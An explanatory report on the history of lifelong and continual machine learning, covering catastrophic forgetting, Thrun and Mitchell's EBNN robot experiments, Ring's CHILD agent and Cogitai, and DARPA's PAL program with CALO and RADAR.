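# Lifelong machine learning programs: what they promised and what they achieved

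## What it means for a machine to keep learning

Lifelong machine learning is the study of systems that learn one task after another over their working lives, keep their old skills, and use those skills to learn new ones faster. Researchers have pursued the idea since the early 1990s, first with robots and later with office software, a program that read the web around the clock, and neural networks, the layers of adjustable numbers behind most of today's AI. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has funded at least two large efforts. Large language models, the most capable AI systems in wide use, still mostly lack this ability. They do almost all of their learning, in the strict sense, before release.

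A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good enough. Once the developer releases the model, its weights stop changing, so people call it a frozen model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did well does not change its weights. A chatbot that seems to remember earlier conversations is looking up notes saved in a separate database.

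Human workers keep learning on the job, and much of their value comes from this. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to do work for the show, such as cleaning up transcripts and picking clips. They were passable from the start and did not improve. Within a session, Patel could rewrite a bad paragraph, show the model the new version and get better suggestions for the next one, but the improvement was lost by the end of the session. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who then has to play Charlie Parker without any practice.

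Developers have reasons to freeze their models. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the drawbacks of updating a deployed system's weights: it requires training infrastructure, it can make the model worse at what it already does well, and every update needs new evaluation and safety testing. Transformer adds that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that learned from every user's feedback.

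A frozen model can still improve at its job if something outside the weights changes. Tablan and colleagues gave two frozen models a store of written rules and ran them through 97 simulated bank-customer requests, four times each. After a failure, the system received the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded on 39.7% of attempts with the store and 24.8% without it. The three researchers work for the company that makes the store, and the test repeats the same requests, so it measures recall of corrected mistakes more than growth in general skill. This still counts as learning after deployment, because the improvement lasts and no engineer had to take the system out of service to retrain it.

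### The basic vocabulary

A new receptionist at a clinic might learn the booking system in the first week, insurance forms in the second and a new telephone system in the third, then find in the fourth that the booking rules have changed. Researchers call a sequence like this a task stream. In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, an evaluation paper from DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) treat uncertainty about future tasks as the distinguishing feature of the problem, since a deployed system does not know in advance how many tasks will come, how long each will last or whether any will return.

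Published experiments are usually tidier than most real jobs, where the work shifts gradually and old duties come back. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes a popular experiment that splits the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, with a marked boundary between tasks. Some methods need those boundaries to determine when to save a copy of the network. A good score on such an experiment is therefore fairly weak evidence of how well a method would work in a real job.

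Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of an old skill when a network trains on a new one. People forget too, but slowly. A receptionist who does nothing but insurance forms for a month gets rusty at booking appointments. The forgetting would be catastrophic if a single morning spent learning the forms left the receptionist unable to book appointments at all.

Stability is the ability to keep existing knowledge, and plasticity is the ability to learn something new. A colleague who knows thirty years of office procedure by heart but can't get used to the new software has plenty of stability and little plasticity. Gains in one often reduce the other. A lookup table is perfectly stable, since adding an entry never disturbs the others, but it can't answer a question that isn't already in it. The trade-off persists in current foundation models, the large networks that developers train once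 and adapt to many uses, as Yildirim, Gok Yildirim and Vanschoren describe in *Unlocking [CLS] Features for Continual Post-Training*.

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on another. Van de Ven and colleagues illustrate forward transfer, in which earlier learning makes a later task easier, with a pianist who learns the violin faster than a beginner would. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on an earlier task. It is positive if the violin lessons sharpen the pianist's ear and improve the piano playing, and negative if the piano playing gets worse. Catastrophic forgetting is the extreme case of negative backward transfer.

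### Why ordinary training forgets

Ordinary training forgets because every task adjusts the same weights. Call the full set of weights $w$, the network's error on an old task $L_A(w)$, and its error on a new task $L_B(w)$. One step of training on the new task replaces $w$ with

$$w - \eta \nabla L_B(w)$$

where $\nabla L_B$ is the direction in which the new task's error rises fastest and $\eta$ is a small step size. The old task appears nowhere in this rule. To a first approximation, the step changes the old task's error by $-\eta\,(\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B)$. If the two tasks pull the weights in similar directions, the old task's error falls as well, and the result is positive backward transfer. If they pull in opposite directions it rises.

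A network that has thoroughly learned the old task is worse off than this suggests. It sits near the bottom of a valley in $L_A$, where the slope is almost zero and nearly every direction leads uphill. The damage then depends on how steep the valley walls are, and they can be very steep. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work on the problem, describes "weight cliffs", where a small change in the weights wipes out earlier learning.

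In the 1980s, researchers already knew that training a neural network on a new task could damage its performance on old ones, but they expected the damage to be mild. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 with primary-school arithmetic.

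McCloskey and Cohen used a tiny network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, as Murre (1992) describes in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*. The input units encoded two digits and an arithmetic operator, and the output units encoded the answer. McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the "twos" facts alone and kept testing it on the ones. Murre reports that the score on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos and to 30% after two. French reports 20% within five runs, 1% after five more, and no correct answers by fifteen.

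The same network learned all the sums without trouble when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together in training, so fifty hidden units were enough to hold both sets. Training on one set after the other caused the collapse. Adding hidden units or changing the learning rate did not fix it satisfactorily. Murre's explanation is that roughly half the hidden units respond to any given input, so almost any two facts share several of them, and sharing as few as two can erase the older fact almost completely.

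McCloskey and Cohen also compared the network with people. In a 1959 experiment, Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for instance) and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. The volunteers forgot the old pairs gradually, but a network trained on the same schedule lost them almost at once. After the amount of new training that left people with about half their old answers, the network had almost none.

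Two findings qualify the result slightly. Other researchers repeated the arithmetic experiment, found the same collapse, and then retrained the network on the ones. It relearned them faster than it learned a completely new set, so some of the old skill had remained in the weights even though the answers were wrong. French notes that later work found cases of deeper forgetting. Humans may also not be typical of animals in this respect. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again, and took as long to make the second switch as the first. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly.

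The order of training data also shapes how developers build language models today. They train on a huge mixture of text before release because mixing prevents the collapse of old skills. Van de Ven and colleagues report that when companies need to add something new, they tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, despite the expense. Transformer compares this to a driver who must retake the entire driving course to learn to parallel park. That is somewhat overstated, since engineers can also continue training on new data with some old data mixed in, and several other remedies exist. But training on the new material alone, as a person would, still puts old skills at risk.

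### Lifelong, continual, never-ending

The field has three names for roughly the same ambition. "Lifelong learning" is traditionally the most demanding of the first two terms. Baker and colleagues define it as learning a series of tasks and using prior knowledge to become a better learner. "Continual learning" developed in research on neural networks and forgetting, and van de Ven and colleagues define it more broadly, as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose make-up changes. Chen and Liu's standard textbook, *Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018), uses "lifelong" for the whole subject and "continual" only for its chapter on deep networks. Researchers increasingly use the two words as synonyms, and this report does too, except where it states a narrower sense. "Never-ending learning" is the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's term for a system that learns many kinds of knowledge over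 years and becomes a better learner as it goes.

### Five questions to ask of any such system

Baker and colleagues argue that a lifelong learner has to meet three conditions. It must keep learning from a changing stream of tasks, its learning must transfer, and it must be able to continue for an arbitrarily long life on limited memory and time. They add that these conditions are partly independent, so that a system can meet one and miss another. Breaking them into plainer pieces, and adding a test of survival in the world, gives five questions:

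1. Does the system learn after deployment?
2. Does it keep its old skills?
3. Does it learn new tasks faster because of them?
4. Can it do this for a long time at bounded cost?
5. Did it outlast its funding?

Learning after deployment comes first because so much research skips it. A laboratory can train a network on twenty tasks in a row, publish the results and ship a frozen copy. The experiment tests a training method, but the product does not learn in use. Commercial language models cause a related confusion. They improve a great deal from one release to the next, but the developer's engineers make those improvements, and a deployed copy does not learn from its own mistakes.

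Old skills need to be tested separately because success at learning new ones can hide their loss. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned the twos addition facts easily, and anyone who tested it only on those would have called it a success. But a retention test can't be used alone to judge a system. A model that is frozen, or that changes its weights so little that it barely learns, forgets nothing and would score higher than a system that learned ten new skills and lost a little of one.

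A system that accumulates knowledge, rather than just storing it, learns new tasks faster. Van de Ven and colleagues observe that if a system always knows which task it faces, its designers can prevent forgetting entirely by giving it a separate network for each task. But each new network then has to learn from scratch. Chen and Liu call this learning in isolation, and contrast it with people, who can learn from a few examples because they already know so much.

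The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to keep all the old data and retrain on everything whenever a task arrives, but the computation this requires grows too quickly to be practical over many tasks. If every task brings the same amount of data, learning $n$ tasks this way takes $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$ units of work, compared with $n$ units for learning each task once. For ten tasks that is 55 units against 10, which a well-funded laboratory may not notice, but for a thousand tasks it is 500,500 against 1,000. Short experiments can't reveal this problem, so the number of tasks in a test matters as much as the score.

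Survival is the crudest of the five, and it depends more on institutions than on algorithms. A claim that a system will learn for years needs years of running to support it, and research grants are shorter than working lives. If users keep a system running after its grant ends, that is also good evidence that its learning was useful. A shutdown is weaker evidence that the learning failed. Programs can end because a manager moves on or a sponsor's priorities change, even if the method was sound, so a "no" here should count against the method only when there is other evidence of failure.

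Whether a program kept its promise depends on what its authors wrote at the time, not on how it scores on these questions. A program that announced a learning assistant and produced useful papers instead did not keep its promise. It would be unfair, though, to fault a 1990s robot for not matching an office worker if nobody had said it would. Predictions are much easier to check when they include dates. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. By that he meant, for example, that after six months an AI video editor would know the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, whom Transformer quotes, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026.

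Many of the older promises had no deadline, so they could never be late. Baker and colleagues describe the purpose of DARPA's program as stimulating fundamental advances in algorithms and assessing the resulting abilities in complex environments, an aim that almost any competent research would satisfy. A reader can still check whether the promised system existed, in the form described, by the time the work stopped.

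## Lifelong robot learning and the first continual-learning agents, 1992–1998

The first sustained attempt at lifelong learning came from robotics. Between 1992 and 1996, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and Sebastian Thrun of Carnegie Mellon and the University of Bonn developed a method for reusing what a robot had learned on one task when it started another. Mark Ring, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, worked separately on a program that would keep building new skills from old ones, and called this continual learning.

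Most robots of the time did one narrow job in one kind of place, using a controller that an engineer had written by hand. Thrun (1994), in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, lists three bottlenecks in this approach. The knowledge bottleneck is that designers can't know everything in advance, such as the layout of the building or the job the owner will want done. The engineering bottleneck is the time it takes to turn even known facts into code. The tractability bottleneck is that, even with a good model of the robot and its world, working out what to do can take too much computation.

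A robot that learns by trial and error could avoid much of this, but robots are slow. A learner that starts from nothing needs more examples as tasks get harder, and a robot has to move to collect each one. Thrun proposed spreading this work over many tasks. A robot keeps the same body from one job to the next and often works in the same building, so anything it learns about those could help with every later job.

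Thrun and Mitchell hoped for much more than robots that could drive around a laboratory. In *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, Thrun mentions service robots that "learn and improve over their entire lifetime" and personal software assistants that do various tasks for various users. Thrun and Mitchell (1994), in *Learning One More Thing*, describe an assistant that reads handwriting and applies what it learned from previous users to each new one. In the foreword to Thrun's *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning* (1996), Mitchell found it "difficult to imagine a future for machine learning" without lifelong learning. They gave no dates for achieving any of this. They set out to test the much narrower claim that a system needs fewer examples to learn something new if it has already learned related things.

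### How explanation-based neural network learning works

Mitchell and Thrun introduced explanation-based neural network learning (EBNN) in a 1992 conference paper, *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*. EBNN adapted an older technique in which a program used hand-written rules to explain why an example had succeeded, then generalized from the explanation. These programs usually relied on the rules being complete and correct. Mitchell and Thrun replaced the rules with neural networks, which were trained on the robot's own experience and could therefore be wrong.

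The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties. It learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the future reward for taking action $a$ when its sensors detect situation $s$. Once $Q$ is accurate, the robot can pick the action with the highest value. In Thrun's experiments, reaching the goal was worth 100 and losing sight of it was worth −100. Each step of delay cut the value by a tenth, so a good move two steps before the final one was worth 81.

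An ordinary network learns $Q$ from pairs of situations and values. EBNN adds information about how the value would have changed if the situation had been slightly different, and it gets this from action models. An action model is a network that predicts what the sensors will report after a given action. It describes the robot and its surroundings, and says nothing about the job, so the same model can serve for many jobs. After each attempt at the task, EBNN does three things:

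1. Explain. The action models run through the recorded attempt and predict each situation from the one before it. "Explanation" here means only this after-the-fact prediction.
2. Analyze. A neural network is a smooth function, so the program can calculate how much a small change in its input would change its output. By chaining these calculations backward from the end of the attempt, it estimates the slope of $Q$ at every situation along the way.
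3. Learn. The program adjusts the $Q$ network to match both the values and the slopes.

Leaving out a term that mixes in the network's existing estimates, the slope at step $t$ is

$$\nabla_{s_t} Q \approx \gamma \; \nabla_{s_{t+1}} Q \cdot \frac{\partial M(s_t,a_t)}{\partial s_t}$$

where $M$ is the action model and $\gamma$ is the discount for delay, 0.9 in the robot trials. Training then minimizes a combined error,

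$$E = E_{\text{value}} + \mu \, E_{\text{slope}}$$

where $\mu$ sets how much the slopes count.

A case with one variable shows why a learner that knows slopes needs fewer examples. Suppose a robot describes its situation with one number $x$, the direction of a marker. Straight ahead is 0, left is negative and right is positive. The true value of driving forward is $90 - 10x^2$, which the robot doesn't know. It has driven forward twice and found values of 80 at $x=-1$ and 50 at $x=2$. The simplest curve through these points is the straight line $70 - 10x$, which gives a value of 100 at $x=-3$, where the true value is 0. Even if the robot knew that the curve was a parabola, $ax^2+bx+c$, it would need a third trial, because it would have only two equations for three unknowns.

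Now suppose the robot has an action model, which has learned that driving forward doubles $x$, because a marker off to one side swings further out as the robot gets closer. Driving forward changes $x$ from 2 to 4, and from −1 to −2. Suppose the robot has also already learned that the value has a slope of −20 at 4 and of 10 at −2. Ignoring the discount, the slopes at the two starting points are $-20 \times 2 = -40$ and $10 \times 2 = 20$. The slope of the parabola is $2ax+b$, so $4a+b=-40$ and $-2a+b=20$, which gives $a=-10$ and $b=0$. Either of the observed values then gives $c=90$. The two trials provide four equations, one more than is needed to find the whole curve.

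If the action model is wrong, so are the slopes, and they can make the learner worse than one that ignores them. EBNN therefore checks how far each prediction was from what the sensors really reported, and multiplies the slope's influence by

$$\prod_{\tau=t}^{T-1}\left(1-\frac{\delta_\tau}{\delta_{\max}}\right)$$

where $\delta_\tau$ is the prediction error at step $\tau$, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest error possible and $T$ is the last step. If every prediction is off by a tenth of the maximum, a slope that depends on ten predictions in a row keeps only about 35% of its weight. Mitchell and Thrun call this a heuristic, and they left open how generally it would work.

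They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or the walls. They trained nine sets of action models of different quality, using from 5 to 8,192 examples per model. The better the models, the faster the robot learned the task, and with the worst models it did about as well as a robot with none. This is what the designers wanted, although the simulation had no sensor noise and each curve averages only three runs.

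### Xavier

Thrun then tried the method on Xavier, a mobile robot at Carnegie Mellon with 24 sonar sensors, a laser range finder and a color camera. Xavier had to drive to a marker in a laboratory. Every three seconds it used 46 values from its sensors to choose one of seven actions, ranging from sharp turns to driving straight ahead. An attempt ended when the robot stopped in front of the marker or lost sight of it.

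Thrun finished training the action models before Xavier began to learn the driving task, and then froze them. He started with about 800 examples and increased them to 3,000 over the course of the research. The 3,000 examples came from some 700 attempts, and he divided them roughly equally among seven networks, one per action. The models carried knowledge from earlier experience to the new task, but nothing the robot learned on that task changed them.

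Thrun ran seven complete experiments of 25 to 40 attempts each. When the marker stayed in one place, Xavier learned to reach it in fewer than 19 attempts with the action models and fewer than 24 without them. In the five experiments where the marker could be anywhere, the figures were 25 and 35. Learning always took less than ten minutes of driving, and each of the seven $Q$ networks needed fewer than 20 examples on average.

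Learning the task in ten minutes is impressive for a robot with 46 inputs, but the action models account for only part of that speed, since Xavier learned quickly without them too. They saved about five attempts in one setting and ten in the other. The ten minutes also exclude the time spent collecting the models' training data. If Thrun had collected those 700 attempts for this purpose alone, the models would have had to help with roughly 70 to 140 similar tasks to save as many attempts as their training used. But almost all of the data came from other experiments with the robot, and a lifelong learner is supposed to reuse data in this way.

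The better evidence for transfer comes from situations Xavier had not met while learning the task. In one test, Thrun kept the marker fixed throughout training and moved it afterward. In another, large obstacles that were absent in training blocked the way. Xavier succeeded more than 90% of the time with the action models and consistently failed without them. The models had captured something about how sensor readings change as the robot moves, which still applied when the marker was somewhere new.

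Xavier still relied heavily on hand-written software. One routine found and tracked the marker in the camera image, and another slowed or turned the robot when its path was blocked, whatever action the learning program had chosen. Learning had therefore eased the engineering bottleneck only for steering decisions. Xavier also learned only one kind of task, a more serious limitation for a paper about lifelong learning. Thrun called much of the work preliminary and admitted to having "not yet studied robot control in the context of multiple tasks in practice".

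In *Lifelong Robot Learning*, Thrun and Mitchell (1995) went a little further with a smaller robot, a HERO-2000. It learned to navigate unfamiliar indoor spaces and to do a simple find-and-fetch task. They kept returning to the example of finding and fetching, since a robot that can fetch a hammer should need less practice to fetch a shoe. They tested this idea more carefully using photographs instead of the robot.

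### Five objects and a shoe

Thrun and Mitchell collected 700 color images of seven objects on white cardboard, 100 of each, varying the object's position and the lighting. They shrank each image to 10 by 10 pixels, a size at which they often had trouble telling the objects apart themselves. The earlier tasks were to recognize a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a Coke can and a book, and the new task was to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses.

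Pictures of a bottle can help a network learn to recognize a shoe, even though they can't be used directly as examples of one, because they show which differences between pictures matter. Moving either object to the left or changing the light doesn't change what it is. In one approach, Thrun trained a "comparator", a network that takes two images and estimates whether they show the same object, whatever the object is. Given one picture of the shoe, the comparator can estimate whether a new picture matches it. EBNN instead calculates slopes from the comparator and uses them to train the shoe network on which changes in an image should alter its answer and which should not.

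Thrun compared methods that used the earlier objects with methods that did not, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The figures below are the percentages of unseen images each method classified correctly. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Method | Uses the five earlier objects | One image of each | 20 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor (copy the label of the most similar image) | No | 60.4% | 81.0% |
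| Shepard's method (average all labels, weighted by similarity) | No | 60.4% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary neural network | No | 59.7% | 88.4% |
| Shepard's method on a learned representation | Yes | 74.4% | 81.7% |
| Comparator | Yes | 75.2% | 87.3% |
| EBNN | Yes | 74.8% | 90.8% |
| One network trained on all objects together | Yes | 62.1% | not reported |

With one picture of each object, three different ways of transferring knowledge all raised accuracy from about 60% to about 75%. Training a single network on everything at once barely helped. With 20 images, most of the advantage was gone, as an ordinary network reached 88.4% and EBNN 90.8%, a small but statistically significant difference. We would expect this if old knowledge mainly substitutes for missing data.

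In one run that Thrun and Mitchell describe, the shoe and the sunglasses happened to be in different parts of their two training images, and an ordinary network learned to tell them apart by position. It classified 52.5% of the test images correctly. EBNN, whose comparator had learned from the other objects that position doesn't matter much, got 85.5%. The test somewhat favored EBNN, because the comparator had also learned that color matters, and Thrun and Mitchell had picked objects that differed in color and size. When they removed the color information, EBNN fell to 57.9% and the ordinary network to 52.4%.

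The title of Thrun's paper asks whether the $n$-th thing is easier to learn than the first, and the results suggest that it is. It is less clear whether the sixth thing is easier than the third. In a longer version, *Lifelong Learning* (Thrun, 1995), Thrun varied the number of earlier objects. EBNN scored 60.7% with none, 73.9% with two and 74.8% with all five, so nearly all of the benefit came from the first two. The comparator used alone improved more with experience, from about 65% with two earlier objects to 75.2% with five, although it did worse with four than with three. Five earlier objects were too few to test whether a learner keeps improving over many tasks.

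Thrun also gave a theoretical argument for why transfer should pay. Learning means choosing one function out of a set $H$ of candidates, and a standard result says that

$$N \ge \frac{1}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. If earlier tasks reveal properties that all the right answers share, such as indifference to position, the learner can throw out every candidate that lacks them. In Thrun's worked case there are $10^8$ candidates, and ten earlier tasks reveal three shared properties, each of which holds for only 1% of candidates. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the number of examples needed falls from about 2,062 to 687. The calculation assumes an error-free way to check whether a task has a property, which Thrun concedes is somewhat unrealistic. It also assumes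 that the tasks really do share the properties. If they don't, the learner risks throwing out the right answer.

Thrun acknowledged the other restrictions. The learner kept all its old images and had access to them when learning each new task, which Thrun called "clearly impractical" when there are many tasks. Training a network on one task after another would avoid the storage, but Thrun pointed out that such networks may quickly forget. The tasks were also all related in the same way. A robot that must both identify objects and locate them needs to ignore position for the first task and attend to it for the second, and Thrun's methods could not handle that mixture.

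### Ring's continual learner

In *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments* (1994), Ring defined continual learning as "the constant development of complex behaviors with no final end in mind". Thrun's robot faced a series of separate tasks and drew on earlier ones to help with later ones, whereas Ring wanted an agent that built a hierarchy of skills, using each skill to develop the next. On a personal web page from 2016, Ring summarized the research program as the question of what single algorithm to give an agent that would then be left to learn forever.

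Ring built an agent called CHILD, for Continual, Hierarchical, Incremental Learning and Development. It learned to move through simulated mazes in which different positions often look identical. An agent that sees only the walls around it may need to turn left at one corner and right at another that looks the same. Researchers call such tasks non-Markovian, meaning that what the agent senses now is not enough to determine what it should do, so it must also use what it sensed earlier.

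CHILD handled this by adding units to its network as it learned. It began with a simple network that linked sensations directly to actions. The weight linking "wall ahead" to "turn left" went up at one of the two identical corners and down at the other, so it never settled. Ring's algorithm, called Temporal Transition Hierarchies, detected such weights and added a new unit for each. The new unit raised or lowered the weight depending on what the agent had sensed one step earlier. If that step was also the same in both places, the new unit's own weights would fail to settle, and the algorithm would add another unit that used the step before that. The agent's memory therefore became longer only where a contradiction required it.

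New skills literally build on old ones, because each unit modifies an existing connection. Ring reports that CHILD quickly solved complicated tasks of this kind, transferred its skills to similar but harder ones, and learned those faster still. On standard tests of learning sequences, the underlying algorithm was more than a hundred times as fast as competing neural networks, but those tests involved learning a single task and don't bear directly on lifelong learning. The claim about transfer is directly relevant, and it went further than anything Thrun showed on Xavier, since one agent carried its skills through a progression of tasks. But the tasks were small simulated worlds, chosen so that each resembled the last.

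Ring (2005), in *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning*, returned to the idea a decade later with a mathematical framework and no experiments. The agent keeps a history of everything it has observed, done and received as reward. It fits a model to that history, uses the model to predict future reward, adjusts its behavior, and repeats this continually. Ring described learning as a function built out of simpler functions. If $F^t$ is the set of components the agent uses at time $t$, then transfer requires

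$$F^t \cap F^{t+1} \neq \emptyset$$

so that some of the old components go into the new model. On this view the agent may face a new task at every moment, and the boundaries between tasks that most experiments rely on disappear. The framework is closer to a real job in this respect. It is no closer on cost, since the agent keeps refitting its model to its whole history.

### The five questions

Xavier and CHILD both learned while they were acting, unlike the systems in most neural-network experiments of the following decades. Neither was deployed in the ordinary sense. Xavier learned for a few minutes at a time under its researchers' supervision, and CHILD ran in a simulator. The part of Xavier that carried knowledge between tasks was no longer being updated by the time it was useful.

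Thrun's methods mostly avoided the problem of keeping old skills. The action models were frozen, so they couldn't forget. After each new attempt, the program retrained the $Q$ networks on a stored copy of every past attempt, an early use of replay. The object-recognition experiments kept every old image. None of these studies checked how well a system still did an old task after learning a new one, and the shoe experiment measured only performance on the shoe. CHILD added new units as it learned, which left more room for old skills, but training could still change the older weights and damage those skills.

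All this work was most successful at speeding up the learning of new tasks. Xavier coped with moved markers and new obstacles, the photograph experiments showed a gain of 15 percentage points across three methods, and CHILD learned faster from one maze to the next. The gain was largest when examples were scarce and the tasks were closely related. Later systems have repeated this result at a much larger scale, most visibly language models that pick up a new task from a few examples in their input.

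The work did not show that a system could keep learning this way for long. Thrun's approach stored all past data, and CHILD grew whenever it encountered a contradiction. Both methods are practical for seven objects or a few mazes, but nobody ran any of these systems for long enough, or on enough tasks, to find out what happens beyond that scale.

The National Science Foundation, the Air Force, Siemens and ARPA (as DARPA was then called) all supported parts of Thrun and Mitchell's work. The ideas and vocabulary outlasted the funding, but the robots did not go on learning. Thrun and Mitchell had promised a research direction and a demonstration that transfer saves data, so it would be wrong to say they failed. The service robots and software assistants that motivated the work remained a hope.

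### What became of the work

Mitchell applied the idea to the web with the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program meant to read it continuously. Thrun moved into self-driving cars and led the Stanford team that won DARPA's 2005 desert race. Ring kept working on continual learning and eventually tried to commercialize it.

In September 2015 Ring founded a company called Cogitai with two reinforcement-learning researchers, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin and Satinder Singh Baveja of the University of Michigan. Sony (2016) announced an investment the following May. The release described technology that would let machines "learn continually from interaction with the real world", build up their own knowledge, and share it with each other. The technology would also make everyday objects that sense and act smarter with use. This is much the same goal Ring had in 1994, with deep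 neural networks added.

In a Cogitai release that Sony (2016) also carried, the Sony executive Toshimoto Mitomo said the company was "deeply aware of how previous claims in AI have failed to pan out". Stone predicted in the same release that continual learning would be the key to future AI systems. SBS's *Sony invests in developing AI technologies* reported that Sony aimed to market products within three years, and that Japanese newspapers expected it to take a 20% stake.

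On February 12, 2019, Cogitai released Continua, a cloud service for businesses. BigDATAwire (2019) reported that the company had a staff of around 15 computer scientists with doctorates. Ring explained how the service worked in the trade press article *CogitAI Launches Continua SaaS Reinforcement Learning Solution* (2019). A customer's software sends the service a description of a situation that requires a decision. The service sends back a decision, the customer carries it out and reports how well it went, and the service learns from the result. Ring called Cogitai's approach "a watershed moment in the industry" in a statement carried by Robotics and Automation News (2019).

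If Continua worked as Ring described, it could learn after deployment, which Xavier's action models could not. But learning from feedback on one customer's decisions is ordinary reinforcement learning running as a service. Ring's description does not include a stream of different tasks, skills that build on one another, or knowledge that passes between machines, the features that had set continual learning apart in 1994 and in the 2016 announcement. Sony's products were also supposed to be consumer electronics, while Continua was a tool for companies.

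Cogitai's leaders soon had other jobs at Sony, which had invested in the company. In November 2019, Sony set up a research organization called Sony AI with Stone among its leaders (Sony, 2019). According to UT Austin's *Building Industry Bridges*, Stone headed the American branch and later became chief scientist. Pete Wurman, who had been Cogitai's vice president of engineering, became a deputy president of Sony AI. According to Sony AI, Wurman led the project behind GT Sophy, an AI driver that is now a permanent feature of the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

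## DARPA's assistant that was meant to learn at work, 2003–2008

In 2003, DARPA started a program to build the kind of software assistant that Thrun and Mitchell had hoped for in the 1990s. It called the program the Personalized Assistant that Learns, or PAL, and hired two teams. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, led the main project, CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), whose name comes from the Latin for a soldier's servant. Carnegie Mellon University started a smaller project, RADAR, to help people overwhelmed by email.

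DARPA (2003) gave SRI $22 million and Carnegie Mellon $7 million for the first phase of five-year contracts. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* puts CALO at $150 million over the five years, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. *Virtual Assistant Era Looms* (Robinson) reports a one-year budget of about $35 million for the whole program, which roughly fits that total. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, told Red Herring (*The invisible secretary*, 2003) that CALO was the largest AI project DARPA had ever funded.

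DARPA promised an "enduring personalized cognitive assistant" that would handle routine office work, help when something unexpected happened, and learn by working with its user. According to DARPA's *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, such software could adapt to new situations "without the need for constant reprogramming", and command centers that needed hundreds of staff could become smaller and more mobile. Red Herring described a civilian version, a software secretary that could book the cheapest flight and cancel meetings that clashed with the trip.

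Unlike the robot researchers of the 1990s, DARPA set a yearly test for the system it had promised. Red Herring reported that DARPA would not let CALO move on to the next stage if it failed.

### Learning in the wild

DARPA used the phrase "learning in the wild" for learning that happens during ordinary use, with no programmer involved. *The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the rule with meeting rooms. It counts as learning in the wild if the system works out that one room's capacity matters and asks the user, who looks it up and types it in, but not if someone copies the specifications of every campus building into the system at once.

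CALO was a large collection of programs that shared a store of knowledge about the user's work. One group managed tasks and the calendar. Another transcribed meetings and tracked their topics and decisions. A third used email, files and appointments to learn who worked on which project and how important each person was. Van Bergen (2017), in *An introduction to CALO*, lists four ways CALO gained new knowledge: instruction, discussion, demonstration and observation.

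Users could change CALO's procedures, the steps it followed for jobs such as registering someone for a conference, by typing instructions. For example, a user could tell it to pay by credit card if the fee was under $500. A program called Tailor found the step this affected and worked out what "the fee" referred to. It then simulated a few possible changes to see how they affected the rest of the procedure, and asked the user to confirm the best one. The result was an explicit rule, much like the notes today's assistants save about a user's preferences.

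The scheduling program, PTIME, learned a user's preferences from their choices. When a meeting request arrived, it offered a few possible schedules and the user picked one. Suppose the user passed over a free slot at 8 a.m. for one at 2 p.m. that meant moving another meeting. PTIME could infer that an early start bothered this user more than a moved meeting did, and score future schedules accordingly. It offered options that differed from each other because a choice between two similar schedules would have taught it little about the user's preferences.

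When PTIME had seen few of a user's choices, some of its suggestions were bad, and informal studies showed that users had little patience for them. SRI's team added a setup stage in which users stated their main preferences. This made the program more useful from the first day, but some of what it knew about users then came from a questionnaire rather than from their choices.

### From an email to a finished form

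RADAR had a component for people who keep a website or database up to date, and it shows how learning from corrections worked in practice. Freed, Carbonell and colleagues (2008), in *RADAR*, describe what happens when an email arrives asking for a new phone number on John Doe's web page:

1. A set of decision trees, trained on earlier requests, ranks the available forms by how well they fit the message. The form for changing a person's details should come first.
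2. A simple statistical classifier picks the record to change, in this case John Doe's.
3. Another model goes through the message, decides which words belong in which field, and puts 555-1212 in the box for the phone number.
4. The user looks at the completed form and either submits it or corrects it.
5. Each correction becomes a new training example. If the program put the number in the wrong box and the user moved it, the program now has one more message in which it knows which words were the phone number.

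The user does nothing beyond the job itself, as DARPA wanted. In tests, the program usually ranked the right form at or near the top of its list. How well it filled in the fields ranged from useless to perfect, depending mostly on how many labeled examples it had for each field. It would therefore have been weakest on rare requests.

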